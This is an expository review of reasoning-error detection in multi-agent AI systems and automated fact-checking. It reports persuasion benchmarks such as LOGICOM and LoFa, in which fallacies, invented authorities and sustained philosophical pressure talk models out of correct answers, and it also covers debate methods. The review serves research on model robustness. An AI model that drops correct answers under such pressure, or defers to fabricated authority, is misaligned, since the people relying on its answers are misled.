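# Detecting reasoning errors in multi-agent AI systems and automated fact-checking

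## What a reasoning error is and how one agent's mistake reaches another

A *reasoning error* is a step in an argument that does not follow from the reasons given for it, whether or not its conclusion is true. Language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text to produce new text, make such errors. They increasingly act on arguments written by other language models, and organisations use them to judge whether public claims are true. In both settings, a model that accepts a bad argument can pass on the conclusion as an established finding, and the next model or person to use it may be unable to tell that the argument was bad.

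### Agents and how they connect

An *agent* is a language model with a role and a task, and often with tools such as web search. Other models or people use its output. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent keeps a history that starts with only the task. The model reads the history and picks an action, such as searching for a word. The tool returns a result, such as a list of files, and the software adds both the action and the result to the history before the model reads it again.

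A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents that pass messages or work to one another. Kim and colleagues point out that these agents lose detail because they must compress their records into messages, whereas a lone agent has everything it has done in one record.

Developers connect agents in several ways. In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output. In a system with a central coordinator, one agent divides the job and collects the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a literature search in which a lead agent splits the user's question and assigns the parts to subagents that work in parallel. In a *debate*, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. A debate can end in a *vote*, which counts the agents' final answers, or in a *consensus*,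 an answer the agents reach through discussion under whatever rule the designers set.

Mistakes can spread in all of these arrangements. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, yet no single component appears to have failed. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that errors can spread between agents and that agents can fail together because they share an underlying model, but it also found little evidence of such failures in deployed systems. The report covers work published before December 2025.

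### The steps of automated fact-checking

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge claims against evidence. It usually targets *misinformation*, which Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) define in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* as false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) organized the research of the time into four steps: find the claim, retrieve evidence, predict a verdict, and write a justification. Systems that use language models often add an early step in which the model splits a compound claim into parts.

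An automated fact-checking system first picks out sentences worth checking, such as "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost twice its budget", and skips others, such as greetings. It splits this sentence into two claims, because the date may be right and the cost wrong. It then retrieves evidence for each claim, usually through a search engine, judges the claim against that evidence, and explains the verdict to a reader. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses a common set of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence.

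Each step in fact-checking depends on the output of earlier steps. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the search tool returns the title and a short extract of the top-ranked page. The model condenses the title and extract into a summary of the evidence, given the claim and its parts. The verdict is then based on the claim, its parts and the summary. The last step does not receive the extract, so nothing in its inputs would show that the summary overstates it.

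One model can carry out all the steps, or several agents can share them. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) has four agents. One splits the claim, one writes search queries, one finds evidence, and one gives the verdict with an explanation. Some designs add a *verifier*, an agent or program that checks other agents' work before anyone uses it.

### Valid, sound and true

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, and *sound* if its premises are also true. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but a valid argument with a false premise may not. A *fallacy* is a recurring pattern of reasoning error that can persuade. For example, a hasty generalisation draws a general rule from too few cases, and a straw man distorts an opponent's position and then refutes the distortion. A slip in long division is also a reasoning error, but it is hardly a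 fallacy because it isn't a persuasive pattern.

Good reasoning and true conclusions often go together, but they need not.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasoning** (valid) | Silicon dioxide has two oxygen atoms for each silicon atom. Pure quartz is silicon dioxide. So pure quartz has more oxygen atoms than silicon atoms. | The commonest element in sand is also the commonest in the Earth's crust. Silicon is the commonest element in sand. So silicon is the commonest element in the crust. |
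| **Bad reasoning** (a step does not follow) | Oxygen makes up about a fifth of the air. So oxygen is the commonest element in the Earth's crust. | Sand is mostly silicon dioxide. So silicon is the commonest element in the Earth's crust. |

The top right and bottom left cells are difficult for a fact-checker. In the top right, each step follows logically, but the argument rests on the false premise that silicon is the most common element in sand. A checker that inspects only the logic will pass this argument, because only outside evidence can reveal the error.

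The answer in the bottom-left cell is correct, so a checker that looks only at answers will pass it. But the answer is correct only by luck, because the air holds far more nitrogen than oxygen, and the same inference would wrongly make nitrogen the most common element in the crust. Pan and colleagues therefore count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure, even though the user got what they wanted. The fact-checking verdicts "supported" and "refuted" show whether a claim is correct, but not whether the reasoning behind it is valid.

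The fact-checker can also make a reasoning error in the same cell, by marking the claim "refuted" only because the argument from air is worthless. A worthless argument can still have a true conclusion, so without other evidence the proper verdict is "not enough information".

In a longer argument, a step can follow correctly from an earlier wrong step and so inherit the mistake. Such a step is a *propagated error*. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from school algebra. The problem gives the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, whose solution is x = 14. The model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, then derives 5x = 9x − 20 from the miscopied equation, where the last number should be 21. From this it concludes that x = 5. That final step is a propagated error but strictly not a reasoning error, because it follows from the line above. You,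 Xue and colleagues note that a model asked to grade all the steps together may pass the last one because the faulty line before it supports it.

They call reasoning "sound" if it follows from its starting claims, which they take as given. Logicians also require those claims to be true. Taking them as given is reasonable for algebra homework, but in fact-checking the starting claims are often in doubt.

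### One mistake, four agents

Suppose a textbook publisher runs four agents in a chain: a retriever, an analyst, a checker and an editor. Someone asks the system for the most common element in the Earth's crust. The correct answer is oxygen.

The retriever searches and passes on one sentence from a reference work, stating that sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The sentence is true and quoted exactly, but it is about sand, and the question was about the crust.

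The analyst receives the question and the sentence, and writes that since sand is mostly silicon dioxide, silicon must be the most common element in the crust. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument as an example of hasty generalisation; the four agents are added here as an illustration. The argument fails partly because sand is a small and unrepresentative part of the crust. Silicon dioxide also contains more oxygen than silicon by weight, since its two oxygen atoms weigh about 32 units together and its one silicon atom about 28. Even if the whole crust were quartz sand, oxygen would still be the most common element.

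The checker's task is to confirm sources. It receives the analyst's note and the quotation, finds the quotation word for word in the reference work, and marks the note "source confirmed". The mark is correct for the quotation, but it applies to the whole note, including the one clause that nobody has examined.

The editor receives only the line "silicon, most common element in the crust, source confirmed," with no mention of the sand. The editor writes the entry and adds that oxygen can therefore be second at best. This is a propagated error, since the conclusion follows logically from the line the editor received, but that line is false.

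No evidence has entered the chain since the retriever's sentence, but the claim looks much stronger than when the analyst first wrote it down, because the agents have added a citation, an analysis and a confirmation, which usually accompany evidence. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that, without new information from outside, a chain of delegated work can do worse than a single decision maker who has the same information and weighs it by the rules of probability. The apparent agreement of four agents is worth even less if they all run on the same model, because they are then likely to share its blind spots.

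A check at any of the hand-offs could have stopped the error, but each hand-off needs a different check. Before the analyst begins, checking whether the retrieved sentence is about the crust is enough. After the analyst writes its note, a verifier can check whether the conclusion follows by asking whether sand could be mostly silicon dioxide while some other element was the most common in the crust. It could, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

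Confirming that the quotation is in its source answers neither question. Pavlíček and colleagues designed their fact-checking procedure with this in mind. Their program first confirms that each quotation appears in its source. An auditing model then reads the quotation and works out what it establishes, without seeing which agent proposed it or which side that agent said it supports. The program admits the finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's. In the publisher's chain, such an auditor would have seen the sentence about sand and the claim about the crust, but not the analyst's "since" connecting them.

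The editor is in the worst position because the record no longer includes the reasoning. It can only test the conclusion with a new search on the composition of the crust, or decline to print the entry and refer it to a person. Pan and colleagues would count the refusal as reliable behaviour. But refusals can cause *false alarms*, which are correct steps or true claims that a checker marks as wrong. An editor that rejected every finding whose argument it could not see would have blocked the silicon entry, but also most of the true entries in the book.

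### Detecting an error and resisting it

If the publisher had told the checker to look for faulty steps, the checker's task would have been *detection*, which means saying, when asked, that a text contains a reasoning error or which step is wrong. Suppose instead that the editor, asked only to write an entry, receives the analyst's full note with its fluent but bad argument. If the model behind the editor would have answered "oxygen" to the plain question, and still answers "oxygen" after reading the note, it has shown *resistance*, which means keeping a correct answer after reading a bad argument against it, with no instruction to look for errors.

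Detecting bad arguments and resisting them call for different experiments. To measure detection, a researcher shows the model arguments and asks whether they are sound. Some of the arguments must be good, or a model that called every argument flawed would get a perfect score. To measure resistance, the researcher asks a factual question, excludes the cases where the model's first answer was wrong, then presents a bad argument and asks again. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this test, even though it would also ignore good arguments, which is undesirable in a debate.

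An agent that can detect a reasoning error may still be persuaded by it. People sometimes buy a car even when they can explain the salesman's trick, and experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of language models.

### Four views and where they part

Researchers disagree about how serious these errors are. Some think the main danger is that models accept bad arguments too easily, and that any system built from them has the same weakness. Others expect agents to correct one another through debate, because the others can object to a mistake that one agent misses. Still others think that how well each agent reasons matters less than how the system is structured, including which agents read whose work and which can stop a hand-off. For fact-checking, some consider false evidence a bigger problem than bad logic, because it will mislead a checker even when every step of its reasoning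 is valid.

Papers disagree on whether a model that can recognise a fallacy is any less vulnerable to it, and on whether an agent changes its answer because of its peers' arguments or merely because they disagree with it. The *adoption rate* is how often an agent that disagreed with a peer switches to that peer's answer in the next round, but it doesn't show why the agent switched.

Whether debate helps is hard to test. An informative test uses a group of *misinformed agents*, whose instructions or sources contain false material that isn't marked as false. The fair comparison is with an *exposure-matched baseline*: the same number of agents with the same false material, who vote without talking to each other. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the question of when interaction between agents amplifies errors and when it dampens them as an open problem. The practical dispute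 is over which safeguards are useful enough to justify the computation they use and the false alarms they raise.

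## The view that agents are too easily persuaded by bad arguments

Some researchers think the main danger in connecting language models is that each one accepts bad arguments too readily. An agent reads its task, its documents and its peers' messages as text, and any of that text may contain an argument. If a fluent argument can persuade the agent to abandon a correct answer, it makes little difference whether the argument came from a peer that made a mistake or from a web page or document that an attacker planted.

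Adding agents may not help, because debate works only if the agents can tell good arguments from bad ones. A verifier that reads another agent's reasons needs the same ability. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a study of how models respond when someone disputes their answers, found that rebuttals with more reasoning were more persuasive whether or not the reasoning was correct. This suggests that an agent that argues at length for a wrong answer does more harm than one that only states it.

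More reassuringly, the study also found that models gave up correct answers less often than incorrect ones in every condition, so they do have some resistance to bad arguments against correct answers. Experiments are needed to measure how strong that resistance is and whether faulty logic is what overcomes it.

### LOGICOM and its headline

Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues reported an early experiment in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2024), using data they collected in July and August 2023. In their benchmark, LOGICOM, one language model (the persuader) tries to convince another (the debater) of a claim. The 200 claims are opposing pairs on 100 topics chosen from a debate feature in *The New York Times*, for example that declawing a cat should be legal and that it should be illegal.

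The debater was either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both made by OpenAI, and the persuader was always GPT-3.5. After each round, a set of moderators, usually running on Google's PaLM model, read the exchange. One checked whether the debater now accepted the claim, another whether the two were still on topic, and another whether they had started exchanging pleasantries. A master moderator then ended the debate or let it continue, up to ten rounds.

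Payandeh and colleagues tested each claim in three scenarios. In the first, the persuader argued alone. In the second, it sent each draft to a helper model, which rewrote the draft to include fallacies. In the third, the helper was instructed to make the draft persuasive and fair, to test whether a second model improves an argument even without fallacies. They ran every scenario three times, for a total of 1,800 debates per debater.

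| Debater | Measure | Persuader alone | With fallacious helper | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Claims accepted, average of three runs | 29% | 37% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | Claims accepted in all three runs | 10% | 17% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | Claims accepted, average of three runs | 37% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | Claims accepted in all three runs | 37% | 56% | 51% |

According to the abstract, fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often and GPT-4 69% more often than logical reasoning did, and later work often repeats these figures. Neither figure matches the raw rates. The average rates give increases of 28% and 81%, and rounding cannot explain gaps that wide. The 70% in the table is close to 69%, but it is for GPT-3.5. Payandeh and colleagues gave the same figures in their 2023 preprint, and the published paper does not show how they calculated them. The raw rates are safer to cite.

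Even those figures seem inconsistent. GPT-4 accepted 37% of the unaided persuader's claims on average, and 37% of the claims were accepted in all three runs. Both figures can be right only if almost no claim was accepted in just one or two runs, but the paper reports such mixed results for about a tenth of GPT-4's data.

The rates also include debates in which the debater agreed from the start. Debaters that initially disagreed with a claim usually continued to disagree. With the three scenarios pooled, GPT-3.5 came to agree in 16% of these debates and GPT-4 in 20%.

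The direction of the effect has better support than its size. With GPT-4 as debater, the fallacious helper succeeded where the fair one failed on 28% of claims, and the reverse happened on fewer than 1%. With GPT-3.5, the gap was much narrower, about 18% to 10.5%. Payandeh and colleagues acknowledge that the moderator sometimes ended a debate too early or misreported the debater's position.

Shen and colleagues object that LOGICOM's topics have no correct answer. A model that moves from "no" to "yes" on whether the school day should be longer has changed its opinion, but it has not made a measurable mistake. Payandeh and colleagues accepted that their claims had no definitive answer, so they compared scenarios instead of scoring the debater's final position. That comparison is still informative, since a debater that weighed arguments well should not find a claim more convincing when its defender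 uses fallacies. But it cannot show an agent giving up a correct answer, which is the danger at issue.

### LoFa: questions with known answers

Shen and colleagues built a benchmark called LoFa ("Logical Fallacy") to meet this objection. They adapted its questions from Farm, a dataset that Xu, Lin and colleagues made for *The Earth is Flat because* (2023) to study whether persuasive conversation can lead models to believe misinformation. Earlier work had mostly shown a model one false message, and Xu and colleagues wanted to see what happened over several turns. Farm draws on existing question sets, with answers that can be confirmed on Wikipedia. LoFa has 1,952 of these questions and 19,492 fallacious arguments for wrong answers, about ten per question.

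A team of agents wrote the arguments. A retriever collected true facts from Wikipedia, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated false claims. Ten writing agents, one for each fallacy, used both to write the arguments. An annotating model sent back any argument that did not show the intended fallacy. Its judgements agreed with those of a five-person panel more than 95% of the time.

The test first gives the model a multiple-choice question and drops the question if the model answers incorrectly. It then presents a false claim with no argument, such as "I believe Brazil is going to host the 2022 World Cup", and repeats the question. If the model now answers incorrectly, the test drops that question too, because the claim alone was enough to change the answer. For each remaining question, the test presents up to three rounds of fallacious argument, and the model answers again after each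 round.

The score is called LFR@k, for "logical fallacy resistance" after *k* arguments:

**LFR@k = valid questions still answered correctly or with uncertainty after argument *k* ÷ all valid questions**

A valid question is one that the model first answered correctly and then, after the bare false claim, answered either correctly or with uncertainty.

Suppose a model gets 16 of 20 questions right. After the bare false claim, it is wrong on 4 of the 16, unsure on 1 and right on 11, so the 12 questions it did not get wrong are valid. After the third argument, it is right on 6 of those 12, unsure on 3 and wrong on 3. LFR@3 counts both the right and the unsure answers, so it is (6 + 3) ÷ 12, or 75%. Resistance in the sense used so far counts only the 6 right answers, so it is 50%.

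The difference comes from counting uncertainty as success, although Shen and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that only a correct answer counts. In one of their sample conversations, GPT-3.5 correctly rejected the idea that people learn faster in their preferred "learning style". It switched to "don't know" after the first argument, stayed there after the second, and accepted the myth after the third. By the formula, it had resisted for two rounds. An agent's uncertainty may be harmless if it sends the question to a person, but the agent no longer gives other agents the right answer.

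The screening also makes LFR@k understate how often someone could talk a model out of a correct first answer. The imaginary model's score excludes the 4 questions on which a bare assertion was enough to change its answer, although these are the failures that show the most gullibility.

### Which fallacies work, and on which models

Shen and colleagues tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, and three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

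Some of the published averages are wrong. The paper lists the smallest Llama's resistance to red herrings as 48.81%, but its results on the four question sets average 68.81%. In GPT-4's row, eight of the ten averages repeat its scores on one set. The LFR@3 scores below are recalculated from the results on the four sets and given as rounded percentages.

| Fallacy | How it works | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
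|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Shifts the meaning of a word partway | 26 | 20 | 29 | 80 | 87 |
| Straw man | Distorts a position, then refutes the distortion | 44 | 45 | 57 | 78 | 85 |
| Appeal to authority | Treats a name or title as proof | 59 | 72 | 80 | 67 | 80 |
| False dilemma | Pretends there are only two options | 57 | 69 | 74 | 84 | 91 |
| Hasty generalisation | Draws a rule from too few cases | 66 | 79 | 85 | 88 | 94 |
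| False cause | Invents a causal link | 68 | 78 | 86 | 89 | 93 |
| Red herring | Changes the subject | 69 | 82 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| Slippery slope | Predicts disaster from a small first step | 75 | 87 | 88 | 91 | 88 |
| Circular reasoning | Uses the conclusion as its own evidence | 77 | 83 | 93 | 89 | 93 |
| Ad hominem | Attacks the person | 78 | 87 | 90 | 86 | 89 |
| **Average** | | **62** | **70** | **77** | **84** | **89** |

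Larger Llama models resisted better on average, with scores rising from 62% to 70% and then 77%. Resistance did not improve with size as consistently as Shen and colleagues conclude, however. The middle model did worse than the smallest on equivocation, and the largest still failed on about seven in ten valid questions. Nearly all the gain on slippery slopes came between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. It is hard to judge the effect of size by comparing models from different companies, because they also differ in training. DeepSeek-V3 had a higher average than GPT-4, though it is well under half the size by the parameter counts that Shen and colleagues give.

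DeepSeek-V3 was more resistant than GPT-4 on three of the four sets of questions, but on the yes-or-no set GPT-4 averaged 91% and DeepSeek-V3 79%. A ranking of models by resistance may therefore depend on how the questions are asked.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that fallacies of distraction and distortion (equivocation, straw man, ad hominem, red herring and appeal to authority) do more damage than flawed reasoning. But the models resisted ad hominem attacks and red herrings about as well as circular reasoning or false causes, and better than false dilemmas. The table supports the narrower claim that the Llama models had particular trouble with equivocation and straw man arguments, while the two GPT models had trouble with appeals to authority.

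In one conversation, a persuader used equivocation to change an answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The model had correctly answered that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup. The persuader argued that Brazil had been the host "spiritually" through its fans, then that it had supplied the most players, then that a Brazilian network had held streaming rights. Llama's reply identified the tactic, praising the persuader as a master of "semantic pivots", but conceded that Brazil was "in a sense" the host, which was defensible under the persuader's new meaning of the word. When asked the original question again, Llama chose Brazil, even though the question still used "host" in its original sense.

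GPT-4 was particularly vulnerable to appeals to authority. On one question set it scored only 39%, and GPT-3.5 scored 23%. In one example, GPT-4 gave the correct date for the first American train and kept it when the persuader simply denied it, but changed its answer after a single argument that cited an invented heritage foundation with an endorsement from Harvard. Shen and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings taught the model to defer to what users tell it, though they did not test this.

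On the same question set, an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4's resistance to nine of the fallacies by about 7 to 19 percentage points, but resistance to appeals to authority fell slightly, from 39% to 37%. The drop makes some sense if the model was checking the argument's logic and the main fault was not in the logic.

To study how a model is persuaded, Shen and colleagues read out the word that each layer of the smallest Llama favoured as the answer. In two failures, the layers past the middle favoured words such as "None", and the last layers then favoured the false answer. In a third case, where the model was not persuaded, the same pattern was weaker. These results are suggestive, but three examples are too few to establish a mechanism.

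### Bad logic or false facts?

GPT-4's trouble with invented authorities points to a bigger problem with LoFa. Many of LoFa's fallacious arguments also contain forged facts, so a model might be persuaded by the forgeries rather than the fallacies.

The instructions for the fact-inventing agent call for fake statistics and made-up study names. In the argument from authority about the Earth's crust, an invented geologist reports that an analysis of 10,000 samples put silicon at 62% of the crust's mass. If that analysis existed, it would be reasonable to change one's answer because of it. A model that accepts this argument trusts evidence too readily, which is a different weakness from failing to notice that a conclusion does not follow from its premises.

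LoFa's only control is the bare false claim. Comparison with this control shows that an argument has an effect beyond that of the claim alone, but not which part of the argument causes it. The model also sees the bare claim only once, while in the sample conversations the persuader restates the claim at the end of every argument, up to three more times. Some of the failures may therefore come from repetition.

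A better test would separate the effects of false facts, faulty logic and repetition. One group of models would read forged facts with no argument, another a valid argument from forged facts, and a third a fallacious argument using only true facts. A fourth would read the false claim as many times as the other groups, but with no reasons given. If models accepted the claim more often after the fallacious argument than after repetition alone, bad logic would be the cause. But if the valid argument from forged facts misled them just as often, the quality of the logic would hardly matter.

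In a side experiment, Shen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 to argue for wrong answers and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the logic. It judged the logic valid in about 25% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9% of GPT-4's. A valid argument for a false conclusion must have a false premise, so these arguments could have served as a test group with good logic and bad facts. But Shen and colleagues used them to compare the models' skill at arguing and did not test them on a reader.

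There is some evidence that bad logic matters apart from any invented facts. The sample equivocation about the crust relies mostly on redefining "abundant", with few invented facts, and equivocation was the fallacy that persuaded the Llama models most often. The sample personal attack, by contrast, includes an invented professor and an invented plagiarism scandal, and models generally resisted that kind of argument well. This evidence is only suggestive because it rests on a few samples, and the invented material in the two arguments differs in relevance as well as in amount.

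LOGICOM has the same confusion. The fallacious helper's instructions list "False information" among the fallacies it may use, next to straw man and slippery slope, and the paper's example of a fallacy at work shows GPT-3.5 changing its position because of false information. False information isn't a reasoning error, though it may be persuasive. Fallacies also don't always make a false claim more persuasive. In a medical study discussed later, they often made models less likely to accept a false claim.

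How well a model resists bad arguments also depends on the skill of the arguer. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the arguments instead of DeepSeek-R1, the three models they retested resisted better, with average scores 3 to 12 percentage points higher. As models get better at writing bad arguments, the models reading them may therefore have to improve just to resist as well as they do now. But the experiment doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1 was better at fallacies or at inventing plausible studies.

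### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old by the field's standards. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023, and Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. No published test appears to measure how well models from late 2025 or 2026 resist different types of fallacy. LoFa's rates are therefore evidence about older systems, and current ones may not fail as often or on the same fallacies.

Other recent studies of persuasion fill only part of the gap. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to talk models out of correct answers and found that how much defenses help depends heavily on the model. They combined four types of appeal with seven persuasion strategies but did not sort their results by fallacy, and the conversations they reproduce are with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

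*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models. It tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A user disputed five well-established facts, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round, for 20 turns each. The user appealed to friendship, exploited the model's earlier concessions, or argued that a system trained on text cannot really know anything, but offered no specific evidence against the facts.

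Every model in the October group eventually endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement. The newer models often withstood the appeals to friendship, and some recognised the manipulation and rejected its premises, but they still gave way to the philosophical arguments. Typically, a model first conceded that its confidence only reflected patterns in its training data, then treated that as a reason to doubt the disputed fact. The second step is a reasoning error, because having learned arithmetic from text gives a model no reason to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4. The user offered no forged evidence, so false content cannot explain the failure as it might in LoFa, although social pressure still could.

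The study provides little evidence of how often this happens. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and marked a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of the five. They also counted suspended judgement as giving way, whereas LoFa counts uncertainty as resistance, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A user who presses the same point for 20 turns is also more like an attacker than like a colleague who leaves one bad note in a file.

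The recent results support a modest form of the worry, which is that a determined arguer can still talk some newer models out of facts they first stated correctly. They do not show that an ordinary mistake by a peer would have the same effect. Making agents impossible to persuade would create another problem, because a model that ignores false arguments may also ignore valid corrections. For this reason, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested models with both misleading and corrective persuasion in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*.

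## The view that agents correct one another by arguing

Supporters of debate see openness to argument as a strength, because agents that can change their answers can also fix each other's mistakes.

### Why argument might favour the right answer

Different agents tend to make different mistakes, so when one gets a step wrong, another may get it right. A wrong step is also easier to attack than to defend, since one counterexample refutes it. And an agent that has settled on an answer may stop looking for evidence against it, whereas an opponent's job is to look for that evidence.

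Human groups provide some support for this view. *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis by Pecher (2026), draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are lazy when they produce arguments but demanding when they judge other people's. Part of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the player must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4. The correct choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

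Pecher reports that about 90% of individuals fail abstract puzzles of this kind, while small groups succeed 70% to 80% of the time if at least one member has the insight. The solution is hard to find but easy to recognise once someone explains it. Many factual questions are different, because someone who hears the correct date of a battle cannot tell from the date alone that it is correct. Debate should therefore correct reasoning errors more reliably than false facts.

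Debate can help only if the agents' errors are at least partly independent. Suppose three agents each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are fully independent, a majority is right on 78.4% of questions, but at least one agent is right on 97.3%. Debate could therefore do far better than a vote if the best argument always won. If the agents all fail on the same questions, they all start out wrong on the same 30% of questions, and none has the right answer to offer.

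Agents must also move towards better arguments more often than towards worse ones. How much more often depends on how accurate they were at the start. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before the debate, *a* the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

**accuracy after debate = p + (1 − p)a − pb**

If 80 of 100 answers are right, and debate corrects 30% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones, it gains 6 right answers and loses 8, so accuracy falls. Debate helps only if *a/b* is greater than *p/(1 − p)*, where *a* is the share of wrong answers corrected, *b* is the share of right answers spoiled, and *p* is the initial accuracy. In this example, *a/b* is 3 and would need to be greater than 4. *Challenging the Evaluator* found that models gave up correct answers less often than incorrect ones, but a small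 difference would not be enough for debate to help accurate agents.

### The original procedure

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a form of debate in which AI agents argue and a human judges. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, dropped the human judge and had the agents, all copies of GPT-3.5, revise their own answers. Each agent first answered the question alone. The program then gave each agent the others' answers and reasoning and prompted it to update its own answer. It repeated this step for a set number of rounds, and by the end the agents usually agreed.

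In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round, one agent correctly answered 595, while the other got the algebra wrong and arrived at 225 by trial and error. In the second round, the second agent accepted the first's figure of 140 rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. It accepted 595 in the third round. The first agent kept its answer throughout.

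Du and colleagues mainly used three agents and two rounds, with 100 questions for most tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for the biographies, of correct facts.

| Task | One agent | One agent revising its own answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
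| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |

"Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate" concluded that debate improves both reasoning and factual accuracy, and that it does more than spread a right answer one agent already has. In one problem, a computer downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute, stops 40% of the way through for a 20-minute restart, and has to begin the download again from zero. The correct answer is 160 minutes. ChatGPT left out the time spent downloading the first 40% again and answered 120, while Google's Bard made a different mistake and answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT answered 160. A vote between the first answers could not have produced 160, because neither agent had proposed it. In a very small test of 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two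 in debate solved 17.

Debate used more computation than voting in this comparison. Three agents that vote produce three answers, while three agents that debate for two rounds produce at least six, and the later answers require longer prompts. On the school maths problems, debate beat voting by only four questions in 100, which could easily be chance. Debate's advantage in arithmetic is more convincing. Du and colleagues did not test voting on the factual tasks because free-form answers are hard to compare, but the exam questions were multiple choice, so a vote would have been simple.

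They also found that the agents were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn slowed agreement but improved the final answers. When every copy of the model gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. This protects true beliefs but should protect shared false ones equally well. Some debates ended with all the agents confidently endorsing a wrong answer.

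### Debating whether news is true

Later researchers adapted debate to detect misinformation, often by assigning the agents fixed sides. An agent told to argue that a story is real does not have to change its position, so the group's accuracy depends on whether the judge can recognise the better argument.

Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), in *Debate-to-Detect*, built a system of this kind with 14 agents, all running on GPT-4o. The system first identifies the topic of a news item and writes a short professional profile for each agent, such as a public health expert for a medical claim. Four agents argue that the item is real and four that it is fake, through opening statements, rebuttals, a free debate and closing statements. One judge then summarises the debate, and five others score it, each on one criterion: factuality, reliability of sources, quality of reasoning, clarity or ethics. Each of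 these five divides seven points between the two sides, and because the total of 35 is odd, there can be no tie.

In a debate over the claim that strong liquor prevents COVID-19, the side arguing that the claim was real relied on anecdotes and a doctor's remark. The "fake" side replied that the remark misquoted the original interview, and cited World Health Organization figures on how strong alcohol must be to inactivate the virus. The "fake" side won by 25 points to 10. Criticism is supposed to bring out this kind of evidence, but the system does not consult outside sources. Both sides relied on what GPT-4o had learned in training, and nothing in the procedure confirms that the interview or the figures are real.

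The scoring also gives clarity and ethics as much weight as factuality. A side could lose on factuality 2 to 5, win each of the other four criteria 4 to 3, and win the verdict 18 to 17.

Han and colleagues tested the system on 4,834 Chinese social media posts and 932 English news items. They had already removed the longest texts, as well as Chinese posts that were too vague to verify. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

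| Method | Chinese posts | English news |
|---|---|---|
| One model, direct answer | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| One model, step-by-step reasoning | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| One model, revising its own answer | 76.3 | 73.7 |
| Simple debate (two debaters, one judge) | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 82.2 | 81.7 |

The system also did best on 596 Chinese news items from early 2025, scoring 83.9% against 78.7% for the simple debate. GPT-4o's training data ended before these items appeared, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

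The simple debate was only about one point better than a single model that revised its own answer, so most of the improvement came from what Han and colleagues added to it. Replacing the five scoring criteria with factuality alone reduced accuracy by 3.3 points on the Chinese posts and 4.9 on the English news, more than removing either the expert profiles or the separate stages. Changing the model used for the judges also had a larger effect than changing the model used at any other stage.

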